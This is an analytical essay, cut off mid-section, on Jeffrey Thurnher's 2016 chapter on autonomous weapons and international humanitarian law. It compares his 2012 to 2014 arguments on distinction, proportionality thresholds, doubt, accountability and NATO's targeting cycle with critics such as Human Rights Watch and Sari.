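# Jeffrey Thurnher's 2016 Chapter on Autonomous Weapons and Military Targeting

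## The chapter, its author and the law it applies

Jeffrey S. Thurnher's *Means and Methods of the Future* (2016) is a book chapter about autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law), which governs how wars are fought. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who was then advising a NATO corps in Germany, concludes that such weapons are unlikely to be unlawful in themselves and that armed forces could lawfully use them in many circumstances. He also expects that people will have to make many important targeting decisions earlier, and further from the front line, than they are used to.

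The chapter is on pages 177 to 199 of *Targeting: The Challenges of Modern Warfare*, a textbook that the Netherlands Defence Academy and the US Naval War College produced together. Its editors, Ducheine, Schmitt and Osinga (2016), meant it for staff colleges, war colleges and university courses in war studies, and hoped that journalists, NGOs and courts would use it too. They define targeting as the deliberate use of military and other means against chosen people or objects to reach a set objective. Thurnher's chapter, the ninth, opens the part on special issues, ahead of chapters on non-kinetic methods such as cyber operations, coalition warfare and the killing of terrorist leaders. Earlier chapters cover the targeting process and the law of targeting, including the rules that Thurnher applies.

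Thurnher begins with the technology and what militaries stand to gain from it. In a note, he quotes the Pentagon as saying that personnel are its greatest single cost and that unmanned systems must reduce the number of people needed to run them. He then covers weapons law, under which a weapon can be unlawful however it is used, followed by targeting law, which governs whether a particular use of a lawful weapon is lawful. The last part deals with the two aspects of targeting that he thinks autonomy affects most. The first is targeting doubt, which is uncertainty about whether a person or object is a lawful target. The second is subjectivity in targeting, meaning the value judgments that the law requires, such as how much civilian harm is excessive.

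In note 6, Thurnher limits the chapter to international armed conflicts, which are wars between states, and observes that some of the rules may not apply in other wars. This limit excludes many of the hard cases. As Charles J. Dunlap Jr., a retired US Air Force general, writes in the preface to *Targeting*, present-day conflicts often involve non-state fighters who wear civilian clothes and embed themselves in civilian areas, and a machine would be especially likely to confuse such people with civilians.

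The chapter's text is behind the publisher's paywall, but the abstract, the 63 notes and the reference list are free to read. The notes mostly cite the legal rules by article number. Thurnher had already explained those rules in a short guide for the American Society of International Law, *The Law That Applies to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), and in a longer article, *Out of the Loop* (2013), written with Michael Schmitt, one of the book's editors. The chapter's reference list includes nothing later than 2013, although the book came out in November 2015.

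### A military lawyer and a campaign for a ban

Thurnher joined the US Army in 1997 and spent four years as an intelligence officer in Germany and Kosovo. After law school he became a judge advocate, or army lawyer, and served with a brigade in Afghanistan. He wrote both 2013 articles while teaching in the Naval War College's international law department, which Schmitt chaired. By the time the chapter appeared, he was a lieutenant colonel and legal adviser at the German-Netherlands corps in Münster, one of NATO's rapid deployable headquarters. *COL Jeffrey S. Thurnher*, an undated profile on the West Point website Articles of War, describes him as a colonel and the senior lawyer of the 82d Airborne Division.

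A disclaimer under the abstract states that the views are Thurnher's own and do not necessarily represent those of NATO, the Defense Department or any government. The chapter is therefore not a statement of American policy, but Thurnher wrote it as a serving officer for a book from two military colleges, and the book's editor had already published the same general position with him.

Thurnher was answering an argument made by Human Rights Watch (2012), which called on governments on 19 November 2012 to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built one. Its 50-page report, *Losing Humanity*, written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argued mainly that such weapons would lack the human qualities that act as a check on the killing of civilians, and that the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for the harm they did would weaken the law's power to deter.

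Two days later the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, which Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes as the first policy on fully autonomous weapons by any country. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the text on the website Lawfare, the armed forces could use human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend manned bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but not to select humans as targets. The directive required a chain of approval and legal reviews for weapons that went beyond these uses.

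Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, read this directive as a general prohibition lasting five to ten years, with loopholes. Thurnher thought that the Pentagon had "seemingly reached a different conclusion" from Human Rights Watch about whether fully autonomous weapons could be lawful. Both readings have some support. The directive did not call for the development of these weapons, but a department that believed them unlawful would have had no reason to write an approval procedure for them.

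The campaign against autonomous weapons grew quickly in 2013. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records the launch in April of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wanted a ban on development, production and use. In May Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, presented a report that called for national moratoria. In November, 117 states that belong to the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms, agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following May. Thurnher's notes stop at the November agreement. They cite it and Heyns, and give the coalition's size as more than 40 organisations. Two of the likeliest builders of such weapons, the United States and Britain, had both denied any plans for them, apart from human-supervised ones, as the notes also record.

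In the preface to *Targeting*, Dunlap predicts that efforts to bar autonomous weapons will fail and adds that "their failure is actually desirable", because the weapons, properly used, could reduce the risk to both civilians and combatants. Ducheine and colleagues are more reserved in their introduction, writing only that the controversy "shows no sign of being settled soon".

### Human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons

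Thurnher takes his definition of an autonomous weapon system from the 2012 directive. The definition is broader than the phrase "killer robot" suggests because it includes human-supervised weapons, which can select and engage targets on their own while an operator watches and can override them. One example is the Patriot missile system, which US forces have used for many years against short-notice missile attacks. Schmitt and Thurnher see only one substantive difference between supervised and fully autonomous weapons, which is that a person carefully monitors the supervised weapon and can override it.

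They had no fielded example of full autonomy to give. The closest was a design by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for an unmanned vessel that would stay at sea for up to 90 days while it found, tracked and attacked enemy submarines. The vessel would be fully autonomous except that it would at first need human approval before an attack, a qualification that Thurnher repeats in *Means and Methods of the Future*.

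Some familiar weapons fall outside the definition or near its edge. A pilot picks the target for a "fire and forget" missile, which then guides itself, so the directive classes it as semi-autonomous. The Phalanx gun, a warship's last defence against incoming missiles, engages automatically based on parameters such as speed and altitude. Schmitt and Thurnher note that some people put it in a separate group of automatic defence weapons because they consider such weapons fixed and purely defensive. Neither feature seems to determine whether a weapon selects its own targets, and the directive's definition doesn't depend on either.

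Schmitt and Thurnher also insist that no autonomous weapon is entirely free of human involvement, because someone has to program it with limits and decide to use it in a given place. Much of Thurnher's later argument depends on these two steps.

The Pentagon kept the definition almost unchanged when it replaced the old directive with a new one, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) found only one change in the wording, the removal of "human" before "operator". The new directive defines an operator as a person, so the meaning stays the same.

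### Weapons law: is the weapon unlawful in itself?

Most of the rules that Thurnher discusses appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party to it, but customary law still binds the country, because rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation apply even to states that have not joined a treaty. There is some dispute about which rules are customary. The US government rejected the conclusions of a 2005 Red Cross study on the question, but Thurnher writes that in practice it has treated many of the Protocol's provisions as legal obligations. He adds that, unless he says otherwise, the United States appears to accept the rules in his guide as custom.

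Weapons law contains two general tests. Under the first, in Article 51(4)(b) of the Protocol, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can aim it at a specific target and it would be as likely to strike civilians as combatants. Thurnher argued in 2013 and again in 2014 that a weapon passes this test if people can supply it with data reliable and accurate enough to direct it at a military objective, regardless of whether a human or a machine makes the final targeting decision.

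Schmitt and Thurnher illustrate the point with the inaccurate SCUD missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Launching them at cities was plainly unlawful, but the SCUD was not an unlawful weapon in itself, because Iraq could have fired it at troops in open desert without endangering civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher apply the same reasoning to a machine that is completely unable to tell a civilian from a combatant. An armed force could lawfully use it where there are no civilians, such as against a tank formation in a remote stretch of desert, or on the high seas far from shipping routes.

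This test is very easy to pass. A weapon that passes it may still be unfit for use in any town or on any road, so the finding that autonomous weapons are "not unlawful per se" gives a commander little help in deciding where to send one. The finding also does not defeat the case for a ban. Human Rights Watch argued that the weapons could not comply with existing law, and Schmitt and Thurnher are right that this confused the lawfulness of the weapon with the lawfulness of its use. But the organisation asked for a new treaty, and states are free to prohibit by treaty a weapon that the older rules allow, as many did with anti-personnel mines in 1997.

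The standard can also become stricter. Schmitt and Thurnher remark that many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today, because weapons have become much more accurate. By the same logic, a crude autonomous weapon that would be acceptable now might count as indiscriminate later, once better ones had changed what people expect.

The second test, in Article 35(2), protects combatants. It prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or superfluous injury, meaning harm that serves no military purpose. Thurnher's standard example is a warhead filled with glass, which needlessly complicates medical treatment. Autonomy doesn't affect the result, because the test concerns the injury a weapon causes rather than how it selects its targets. An aircraft carrying glass-filled warheads would be unlawful whether it was autonomous or piloted.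 Thurnher's answer on this test is the stronger of his two on weapons law, and it doesn't depend on how good the technology will become.

Before a state fields a new weapon, its lawyers must check it against both tests and any other specific prohibition. Article 36 of the Protocol requires this legal review, and Thurnher treats the duty as customary law for weapons, so that it binds the United States too. The 2012 directive requires a review early in development, another shortly before fielding, and a further one after any significant modification. It is not obvious when a weapon that learns from experience, as Schmitt and Thurnher expect future systems to do, would need that further review, because its behaviour could change without any engineer altering it. Thurnher mentions in a note to *Means and Methods of the Future* that some commentators want a more "holistic" review for autonomous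 systems.

### Targeting law: is this use of it lawful?

A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier who uses it to shoot a prisoner of war commits a crime. Targeting law governs how weapons are used, and it applies anew to each attack, however thoroughly lawyers reviewed the weapon beforehand. Thurnher concentrates on three of its rules.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Thurnher calls it the most fundamental principle of the law of armed conflict. How well a weapon must be able to make this distinction depends on where the force uses it.

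Proportionality applies when an attack on a lawful target is likely to harm civilians. The Protocol prohibits such an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It gives no figure or formula for what is excessive. Traditionally, a human commander makes that judgment, and others then assess whether it was reasonable.

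Article 57 requires an attacker to take feasible precautions, which means doing what is practicable to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. What is practicable depends on the military and humanitarian circumstances at the time, so under this rule too, someone must make a value judgment. In 2013 Thurnher thought that getting an autonomous weapon to make that judgment reasonably might be one of the biggest obstacles to complying with the law.

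## What Thurnher argued from 2012 to 2014

Thurnher (2012) wrote *No One at the Controls* for military commanders rather than lawyers. He urged the United States to "fully commit itself to harnessing the potential of fully autonomous targeting" so that rivals would not overtake it. The article came out in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a National Defense University journal, in the last quarter of 2012. It mentions neither Human Rights Watch's call for a ban nor the Pentagon's directive, both published that November. Thurnher said that American policy at the time was to keep a human in the loop for lethal decisions, and that uncertainty about the law was one of the main reasons. He argued that the law was not much of an obstacle.

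In 2013 Schmitt and Thurnher discussed the legal questions at greater length in *Out of the Loop*, and Thurnher returned to them alone in a book chapter published in 2014. His conclusion hardly changed over those two years, but the reasoning about civilian harm became much more detailed, and he gave critics a different answer on who is responsible for an unlawful attack.

### The military case for autonomy

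Thurnher thought in 2012 that the technology was close. His two main examples were IBM's Watson, a computer that had beaten human contestants on the quiz show *Jeopardy* the year before, and Google's driverless cars, which had covered about 140,000 miles in California with only occasional human help. He was impressed that both systems learned from data, much as people learn from examples.

He gave three reasons why armed forces would want weapons that need no operator. First, it took scores of people, from pilots to intelligence analysts, to run a single remotely controlled aircraft, and the American fleet had grown from fewer than 50 unmanned aircraft in 2000 to over 7,000 in 2010. Schmitt and Thurnher later cited an estimate of at least 55 people for one Predator drone. Second, future battles might move too fast for human controllers, so a force without autonomous weapons could not compete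 with one that had them. Third, enemies were getting better at jamming satellite links and at cyber-attack, and a weapon that depends on an operator cannot complete its mission once the link fails.

These reasons do not all support the same kind of weapon. A force short of staff could have one operator supervise several weapons and keep the power to stop any of them. Speed and jamming are better arguments for full autonomy, since an operator may be too slow to approve an attack or unable to reach the weapon. But those same conditions also make a weapon hard to stop, which is a problem for the safeguards Thurnher goes on to recommend.

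### Four control measures

Thurnher expected the law to permit autonomous weapons in "the vast majority of circumstances". He tested them against distinction, proportionality, the ban on unnecessary suffering, and military necessity. A year later, he and Schmitt no longer counted military necessity as a separate rule. He also considered the legal questions complicated and unresolved, so he advised commanders to add four controls, partly for their own protection.

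A commander should make sure that the software contains the current rules of engagement, the orders that set when a force may attack, along with any national restrictions. When the orders change, the software must change quickly too. Thurnher saw that this would be hardest with underwater weapons, which may be out of contact with headquarters. He wanted commanders to be able to recall and reprogram any weapon they could not update in the field.

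He also advised limits on place and target. The weapons would be best suited to use underwater or in other areas with few civilians, such as the demilitarised zone in Korea. Elsewhere, they might be appropriate against targets of particularly high value. Keeping the weapon away from civilians reduces the harm it can do, but reserving it for important targets only makes an attack easier to justify, because proportionality allows more civilian harm when the military advantage is greater. The second limit could put the weapon in a crowded city in pursuit of an enemy leader.

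Thurnher also recommended using the weapons mostly in high-intensity fighting against a declared hostile force. Soldiers may attack members of such a force because they belong to it. In a counterinsurgency, permission to fire depends more often on what a person does, such as showing hostile intent, and civilians and fighters are hard to tell apart. He thought it might be best to avoid autonomous weapons in counterinsurgencies, and in emergencies where the target was not on a list prepared in advance. That would have ruled out their use in much of the fighting in Afghanistan, where American forces were at war when he wrote.

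His last measure was a human override that would let a commander immediately shut down or recall the weapon, combined with triggers that would require the weapon to request guidance. For example, it would have to do so before firing if it estimated that an attack would harm more civilians than the commander had allowed. Thurnher warned that this oversight would not be effective if the operator were a "rubber stamp". The operator would need a clear picture of what the weapon was facing and procedures for deciding quickly.

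If jamming cuts a weapon off from headquarters, the weapon can still respond to a trigger by holding its fire, but it cannot receive an override order to stop. Thurnher wanted autonomous weapons partly because the enemy may cut the link, so the override would be least reliable in the conditions for which he recommended them. A commander would then have to depend on the limits already in place when the weapon was launched.

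### Proportionality and the tank example

In 2012 Thurnher thought it unclear whether a robot's assessment of whether civilian harm was excessive could satisfy the law. He suggested that a commander instead set the permitted civilian harm for a mission. *Out of the Loop* develops that suggestion into a method. Much of the passage describing this method had already appeared in February 2013 in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2013), which Schmitt wrote alone in reply to Human Rights Watch.

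The method starts with the part of the problem that software can handle, which is estimating collateral damage, or incidental harm to civilians and their property. Armed forces already have a standard procedure for this. It calculates an expected number of civilian casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, the probability that civilians are in nearby buildings, and what those buildings are made of. Thurnher spoke about the procedure on a Naval War College panel in October 2012. Because it relies on objective data and algorithms, Schmitt and Thurnher had no doubt that a weapon could run something like it.

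Forces that use the procedure use the estimate as a guide to how senior the approving officer must be. The estimate does not settle whether the attack is lawful, and the officer still weighs the expected harm against the military advantage. Whether the decision is lawful depends on what the officer could reasonably expect, not on what happened. If an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths and fifteen people die, the attack still complied with the rule, as long as five deaths would not have been excessive.

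Military advantage is the difficult half of the assessment because it depends on context. Destroying a command post in a strike that kills five civilians gains more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. A tank firing on friendly troops is worth more as a target than one far behind the front. Schmitt and Thurnher accepted that software would not soon be able to make robust assessments of this kind by itself. A person would therefore do the weighing beforehand and give the weapon a pre-set threshold of expected civilian harm, above which it must not attack.

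They wrote that in a high-intensity war it would generally be reasonable to value an enemy tank at one civilian casualty. A weapon with that threshold would attack a tank if it calculated that one civilian would be harmed, and refrain if it calculated two. If the fighting was so light that destroying a tank did not justify any civilian casualties, a commander whose weapon had a fixed threshold would have to leave the weapon behind. The figure of one civilian first appears in the joint article. Schmitt had written only "X" at the same point in his own.

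Operators could set an adjustable threshold just before launch, or change it remotely while the weapon was searching for targets. Schmitt and Thurnher expected that software would eventually adjust the threshold itself, using variables that people had specified. It might accept more civilian harm for each tank in a concentration of tanks, because together they pose a greater threat, and more for a tank heading towards the front than for one heading away. They give no figures, but if the raised limit were two civilians per tank, the weapon would spare a lone tank near two civilians and attack the same tank once others had joined it.

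In his guide of January 2013, Thurnher had suggested something similar, a sliding scale under which the weapon would regularly receive an updated value for each target. In 2014 he added that values chosen in advance by someone at a distance from the weapon would have to be extremely conservative.

In the tank example, the limit of one civilian per tank does not restrict how many civilians die over the whole mission. A weapon that found ten tanks spread through a village could attack them all, with ten expected civilian deaths, without exceeding its limit. A human commander might approve the first strike but hesitate well before the tenth. A second limit, for the whole mission, would deal with this, and Thurnher's 2012 suggestion can be read as one.

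### The objection that software cannot judge proportionality

Human Rights Watch had objected that proportionality takes "more than a balancing of quantitative data", and that nobody could program a robot to duplicate the psychological processes behind human judgment. Its *Losing Humanity* (2012) concluded more generally that autonomous weapons could not apply human judgment to subjective tests and might struggle with complex, changing situations.

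Schmitt and Thurnher answered that the law requires reasonableness, not perfection. Neither a machine nor a soldier deciding quickly in confusing circumstances could account for every situation, and the same standard applies to both. They also argued that, for the immediate future, a person would still make the proportionality decision by choosing the weapon's settings, launching it into a particular area or changing the settings remotely.

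Elsewhere in the article they give examples of human failure. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, believing it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots made a close visual pass of two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. These cases are evidence against the assumption that a human in the loop prevents disasters. They don't help much with proportionality, though, because both mistakes were about what the target was, not about how much civilian harm a genuine military target would justify, which better sensors cannot determine.

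Human Rights Watch was right on the narrow point, and Schmitt and Thurnher largely conceded it when they wrote that machines would not soon be able to assess military advantage on their own. Their better answer is that a machine doesn't need to assess it if a person already has. The remaining dispute is whether a judgment about tanks in general can replace a judgment about the advantage expected from a particular attack. Schmitt and Thurnher write that military advantage generally calls for case-by-case decisions.

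A low threshold largely solves this problem. If the threshold is reasonable for the least valuable tank the weapon is likely to find, it is reasonable for the others too. It fails only for a target with no military value, such as a wreck that the software misclassifies as a working tank, because any civilian death would then be too many.

Software that adjusts its own threshold is harder to defend. If it raises the threshold based on the number of tanks or their direction, it is estimating military advantage, if only by crude rules. Tanks driving away from the front may be retreating or moving to attack elsewhere, and a rule about direction cannot distinguish the two. The Human Rights Watch objection, which a fixed and cautious threshold mostly avoids, therefore applies to this software.

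### Responsibility for unlawful attacks

Critics also asked who would answer for an unlawful killing if no person had chosen the target. In 2012 Thurnher replied that the weapon's lawfulness did not depend on whether a person could be held accountable. He wrote that the need to hold someone accountable might be "visceral", a word he took from a critic, but that the law did not definitively require it. He argued that the state would probably be responsible instead, much as it would if a sophisticated mine exploded incorrectly and injured a civilian.

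Human Rights Watch considered each possible defendant. Commanders are responsible for a subordinate's war crime if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. This would probably cover a commander who knew that a weapon might attack civilians unlawfully and recklessly deployed it anyway. But a commander without such a warning could not reprogram a fully autonomous weapon mid-mission or effectively punish it afterwards. A programmer would be criminally liable only for causing the unlawful act intentionally. Suing the manufacturer was unrealistic for victims of war, who are often poor and displaced, and altering a robot's software was unlikely to satisfy them. Human Rights Watch's *Reviewing the Record* (2019) lists a later 38-page report on these obstacles in criminal and civil law.

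By 2013 Thurnher had a different reply. Schmitt and Thurnher called the question of whom to hold responsible "very reasonable" and answered that someone would be, because a person must decide how to program the weapon and when to launch it. They argued that anyone who programs it to commit war crimes is accountable for them. An operator who sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into an area where the two are mixed commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack. Superiors are criminally responsible if they ordered the attack, if they knew it was coming and failed to stop it, or if they learned of it later and did nothing to hold anyone accountable. Designers are not responsible unless they built the weapon specifically to commit a war crime.

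Apart from the point about designers, nearly all of this passage comes from Schmitt's February article, often word for word, so the new reply probably came from Schmitt. Thurnher repeated it in 2014 and extended it to less obvious cases. He wrote that people could also be responsible for an unreasonable decision to deploy the weapon, including one that left too much time between launch and attack, and for the targeting judgments behind the strike. He thought this might call for a broader view of legal responsibility.

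Thurnher's legal position changed in emphasis. He did not write in 2012 that no individual could be responsible, and he recommended his control measures partly to increase accountability. A state and an individual can both be responsible for the same attack. His reply to critics, however, became a different argument. In 2012 he argued that even if nobody could be held accountable, that would not make the weapon unlawful, whereas in 2013 and 2014 he argued that there would be somebody to hold accountable.

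The later argument is better. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to punish people who commit or order grave breaches, the most serious violations, so holding the state responsible was never enough. The later argument is also closer to what governments have since accepted. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) records that the members of the Convention on Conventional Weapons agreed in 2019 that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained".

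Thurnher and Human Rights Watch disagree less about responsibility than their conclusions suggest. Both would hold a reckless commander responsible and punish a programmer who meant to cause a crime. They differ over accidents in which people program and launch a weapon carefully, but it kills civilians because its software does something nobody predicted. Ordinary weapons malfunction too, but Human Rights Watch, following the philosopher Robert Sparrow, argued that unpredicted choices are inherent in a weapon that chooses for itself. Schmitt and Thurnher promise accountability for "recklessness or criminal misuse", which does not cover such accidents. Thurnher's 2014 standard of reasonableness covers somewhat more, but an unreasonable mistake is not always a crime, and the people involved may have acted reasonably. His 2012 reply, that the state is responsible, comes closest to covering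 these accidents, but he did not repeat it in 2013 or 2014.

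## The 2016 chapter: human judgment earlier in the targeting cycle

In 2014 Thurnher thought the law might need to develop in two areas: subjectivity in targeting, and responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does. In the abstract of *Means and Methods of the Future*, he keeps subjectivity but replaces responsibility with targeting doubt. Schmitt and Thurnher had already discussed doubt and subjectivity one after the other in 2013. Both topics suit a textbook on targeting because an officer has to settle them before an attack, whereas questions of responsibility mostly arise afterward.

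Thurnher's main claim is that many targeting decisions will move earlier and further from the front, which means that states will have to adjust their targeting procedures. He made part of this point in 2014, when he wrote that the value judgments might come earlier in the targeting cycle, sometimes before launch. The 2016 chapter's reference list contains no joint or NATO targeting manual, perhaps because other chapters of the textbook describe the process, but readers need to look at the cycle itself to see which decisions would move.

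### The six phases of NATO's cycle

In *NATO's Targeting Process*, Roorda (2015) followed the alliance's doctrine phase by phase to find where people control an autonomous weapon. Roorda thanks Thurnher and three others for comments.

Before the cycle begins, NATO's governing council approves broad sets of targets, such as transport or electric power. In phase 1, staff turn the commander's goals into concrete tasks. In phase 2, they develop individual targets, check that each is lawful and rank them. In phase 3, they compare the available weapons and first consider using an autonomous one. They rule it out if it cannot achieve the desired effect or meet the legal requirements. In phase 4, the commander assigns weapons to targets and may attach limits. In phase 5, a unit plans the mission in detail and carries it out. In phase 6, staff assess the results, which feed back into phase 1.

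Phase 2 can produce a specific target, such as a particular vehicle at a known place, or only a type of target, such as enemy vehicles of a certain model. Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff have already located and developed, while dynamic targeting covers those that appear, or that staff locate, during operations. A weapon that searches for its own targets is most useful when people know the type of target but not its location.

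For Roorda, the most important decision comes in phase 5, at the last moment when people can influence the violent effects. For a sniper, this is when he pulls the trigger. With a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes some time after launch. With a weapon that searches for tanks by itself, it comes at launch, even though the weapon may not fire until much later. Whoever launches it must therefore consider how the situation could change in the meantime, as well as how the weapon is likely to behave and how good the intelligence is. If this assessment is unsatisfactory, the commander can shrink the search area, shorten the mission or restrict the weapon to targets that do not look like anything civilian nearby.

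Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), which draws on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, also finds that target selection extends over several phases. She suggests that intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. Thurnher's prediction is therefore less radical than it sounds, because in a planned air strike people already make most of the decisions early and far from the front. The greater change would be at the end of the cycle, where there would no longer be a pilot or gunner who looks at the target and can still call off the attack.

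### How much doubt bars an attack

That last look often determines whether a target is lawful. Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Schmitt and Thurnher add that the presumption covers bystanders, so an estimate of civilian harm must include people whose status is unclear. Article 52(3) contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Thurnher writes in note 56 that it is unclear whether the rule on objects is customary law, but he expects states to design their autonomous weapons to comply with it anyway.

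Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. Schmitt and Thurnher thought that some doubt always exists in practice and does not alone bar an attack, and in note 57 Thurnher mentions an Israeli position that only "significant" doubt about an object counts. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, shows how far official standards still differ. According to the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, an attacker with even slight doubt must seek more information. The British manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation.

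Schmitt and Thurnher proposed that doubt should bar an attack if it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same or similar circumstances, given the danger to friendly forces, the value of the target and the chance of another opportunity. For an autonomous weapon, they would ask whether a reasonable person with all the information available to the weapon would attack. They thought software could in theory estimate the likelihood that a target is lawful. A small body might indicate a child and lower the estimate, and a person firing a weapon would raise it. The weapon would not attack if the estimate was below a pre-set threshold.

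In this example, which uses invented numbers, a weapon is searching for rocket launchers mounted on lorries and may attack only if a target is at least 95 per cent likely to be a launcher. Its software recognises 95 of every 100 launchers but also mistakes 2 of every 100 civilian lorries for launchers. If the area contains equal numbers of the two, there will be 2 false alarms for every 95 correct ones, so an alarm is right about 98 per cent of the time and the weapon may attack. If civilian lorries outnumber launchers by ten to one, there will be 20 false alarms for every 95 correct ones. An alarm is then right only about 83 per cent of the time, so the weapon holds fire unless it gets better evidence, such as a rocket leaving the vehicle.

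Under Norway's standard, 83 per cent would be enough. The software only compares two numbers, and the legal judgment lies in choosing the 95 per cent threshold. Even that strict threshold allows some mistakes, since an alarm that is right 98 per cent of the time is wrong one time in fifty.

The right threshold also varies from battle to battle. Schmitt and Thurnher accept more doubt in heavy fighting than in a quiet area, so a weapon with a fixed and fairly permissive threshold might be lawful only in heavy fighting. Sari thinks it is wrong to look for a single figure, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would do. But he agrees that a weapon can apply the legal presumption by holding fire below a set level of confidence.

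Schmitt and Thurnher thought machines had one advantage, because a weapon with no crew can wait until someone shoots at it, or even be sacrificed to expose an enemy fighter. If so, its threshold for attacking should usually be stricter than a soldier's. A reasonable soldier may shoot despite some doubt partly because waiting could be fatal, but that reason applies to an unmanned weapon only when other people depend on it for protection. Schmitt and Thurnher also expected strict thresholds, but as a matter of policy, because no human would be in the loop.

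### Setting the values and giving the order

Choosing a threshold for doubt is one of several value judgments that targeting law requires. As with civilian harm, Schmitt and Thurnher thought a weapon that could not make such judgments could still be lawful, because people would make them at two earlier points.

People first exercise judgment when they set the weapon's values, including its limits on doubt and civilian harm. This happens during development if the values are fixed, and before or during the mission if they are adjustable. Schmitt and Thurnher compare these limits to rules of engagement, which can be stricter than the law.

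The later point, which the chapter calls the "decisive juncture", is when the commander orders the weapon into a particular battle. The commander has to understand the weapon's range, the blast radius of its munitions, and the value judgments already built into it. A commander who cannot change the threshold must decide whether the weapon would still perform lawfully there. Whether the order was reasonable depends partly on how many relevant features of the area the weapon could assess, and how accurately.

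Different people may make these two decisions. An engineer and a lawyer in the capital might fix a threshold years before an officer in the field orders the attack. In that case, Thurnher's argument depends on the officer understanding what the engineer and lawyer chose. The officer needs to know both the threshold and, as the example of the lorries shows, how reliable the weapon's estimate will be among the vehicles actually there.

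Roorda points out the paradox that a sophisticated weapon may be able to operate lawfully in more complicated places than a simple one, yet a careful commander may restrict it more tightly because its behaviour is harder to predict. If commanders do this, much of the military benefit Thurnher expected from autonomy would depend on training and testing as well as better software.

### The time since the last human decision

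A commander's order depends on information that goes out of date. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that as more time passes since a person last programmed the weapon, the risk of results the commander did not anticipate grows, and the order generally becomes less reasonable. In 2014 Thurnher treated the expected time between launch and strike as something that must itself be reasonable.

The same invented numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose an operator programs the weapon for an area with equal numbers of launchers and civilian lorries. Two days later, families fleeing the fighting have brought in more lorries, and civilian lorries now outnumber launchers ten to one. The software still uses the old ratio, so it calculates 98 per cent confidence when the correct figure is 83. The weapon therefore attacks, without any malfunction or change in the threshold.

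Schmitt and Thurnher recognized this danger, warning that a weapon's settings could be based on an outdated study of daily life in the target area. They cited reports of displaced civilians as a reason to adjust a weapon remotely. But they acknowledged that for weapons operating underwater or under heavy jamming, the last chance for human judgment will probably be at launch.

The Pentagon's 2012 directive also required weapons to be designed to complete their attacks within a period consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or seek further instructions. Neither the directive nor Thurnher gives a maximum number of hours. A single figure would not work well because relevant conditions may change less over three months in a remote part of the ocean than over one hour on a road out of a besieged city. A commander needs to estimate how soon the assumptions behind the settings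 could become false, and set the weapon to stop before then.

### What "selecting" a target means

Autonomous weapons are usually defined as weapons that select their own targets, which seems to contradict Thurnher's claim that people still make the main targeting decisions. Sari resolves much of this apparent contradiction by treating selection as a gradual process in which people, and increasingly software, narrow a large pool of possible targets. A weapon in the field typically performs only the last part of this process.

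Thurnher's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that can circle over an area searching for enemy radars. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars, as a category, are lawful targets, and they load a library of the signals these radars emit. The Harpy then finds an individual radar by comparing the signals it detects with the library. It dives on a radar that matches and aborts the attack if the radar stops transmitting.

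This division of work matters legally because, in Sari's reading, the duty to verify a target applies to the specific person or object under attack. Nobody can complete that verification when launching a Harpy, because there is no specific radar to verify yet. Sari uses this point against the International Committee of the Red Cross, which holds that only people may make the legal determinations and so must make them before activation, for every strike that might follow. He argues that if the law required people to make the whole assessment, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion that neither the Red Cross nor most states accept.

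Thurnher's position has a similar weakness, since he too assigns the judgments to people and expects them to make most of these by launch. Schmitt and Thurnher partly answer this by arguing that the weapon makes only objective calculations within limits that people have chosen. This describes the Harpy well, because the radar signal it detects also defines the category. The answer is less convincing for a weapon that has learned from images to recognize rocket launchers. Such a weapon relies on visual features that only tend to go with launchers, and perhaps no person ever chose or examined them. Sari adds that if the software can alter those features or its own threshold, it is hard to say whether it is applying a human judgment or replacing it.

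Sari's solution is to accept that a machine can do part of the legal work if it meets the standard the law requires of people. He finds nothing in the Protocol that forbids this, although people must take part where that is feasible and would make the result more reliable. His claim is bolder than Thurnher's but fits better with what these weapons do.

### Objections to judgment in advance

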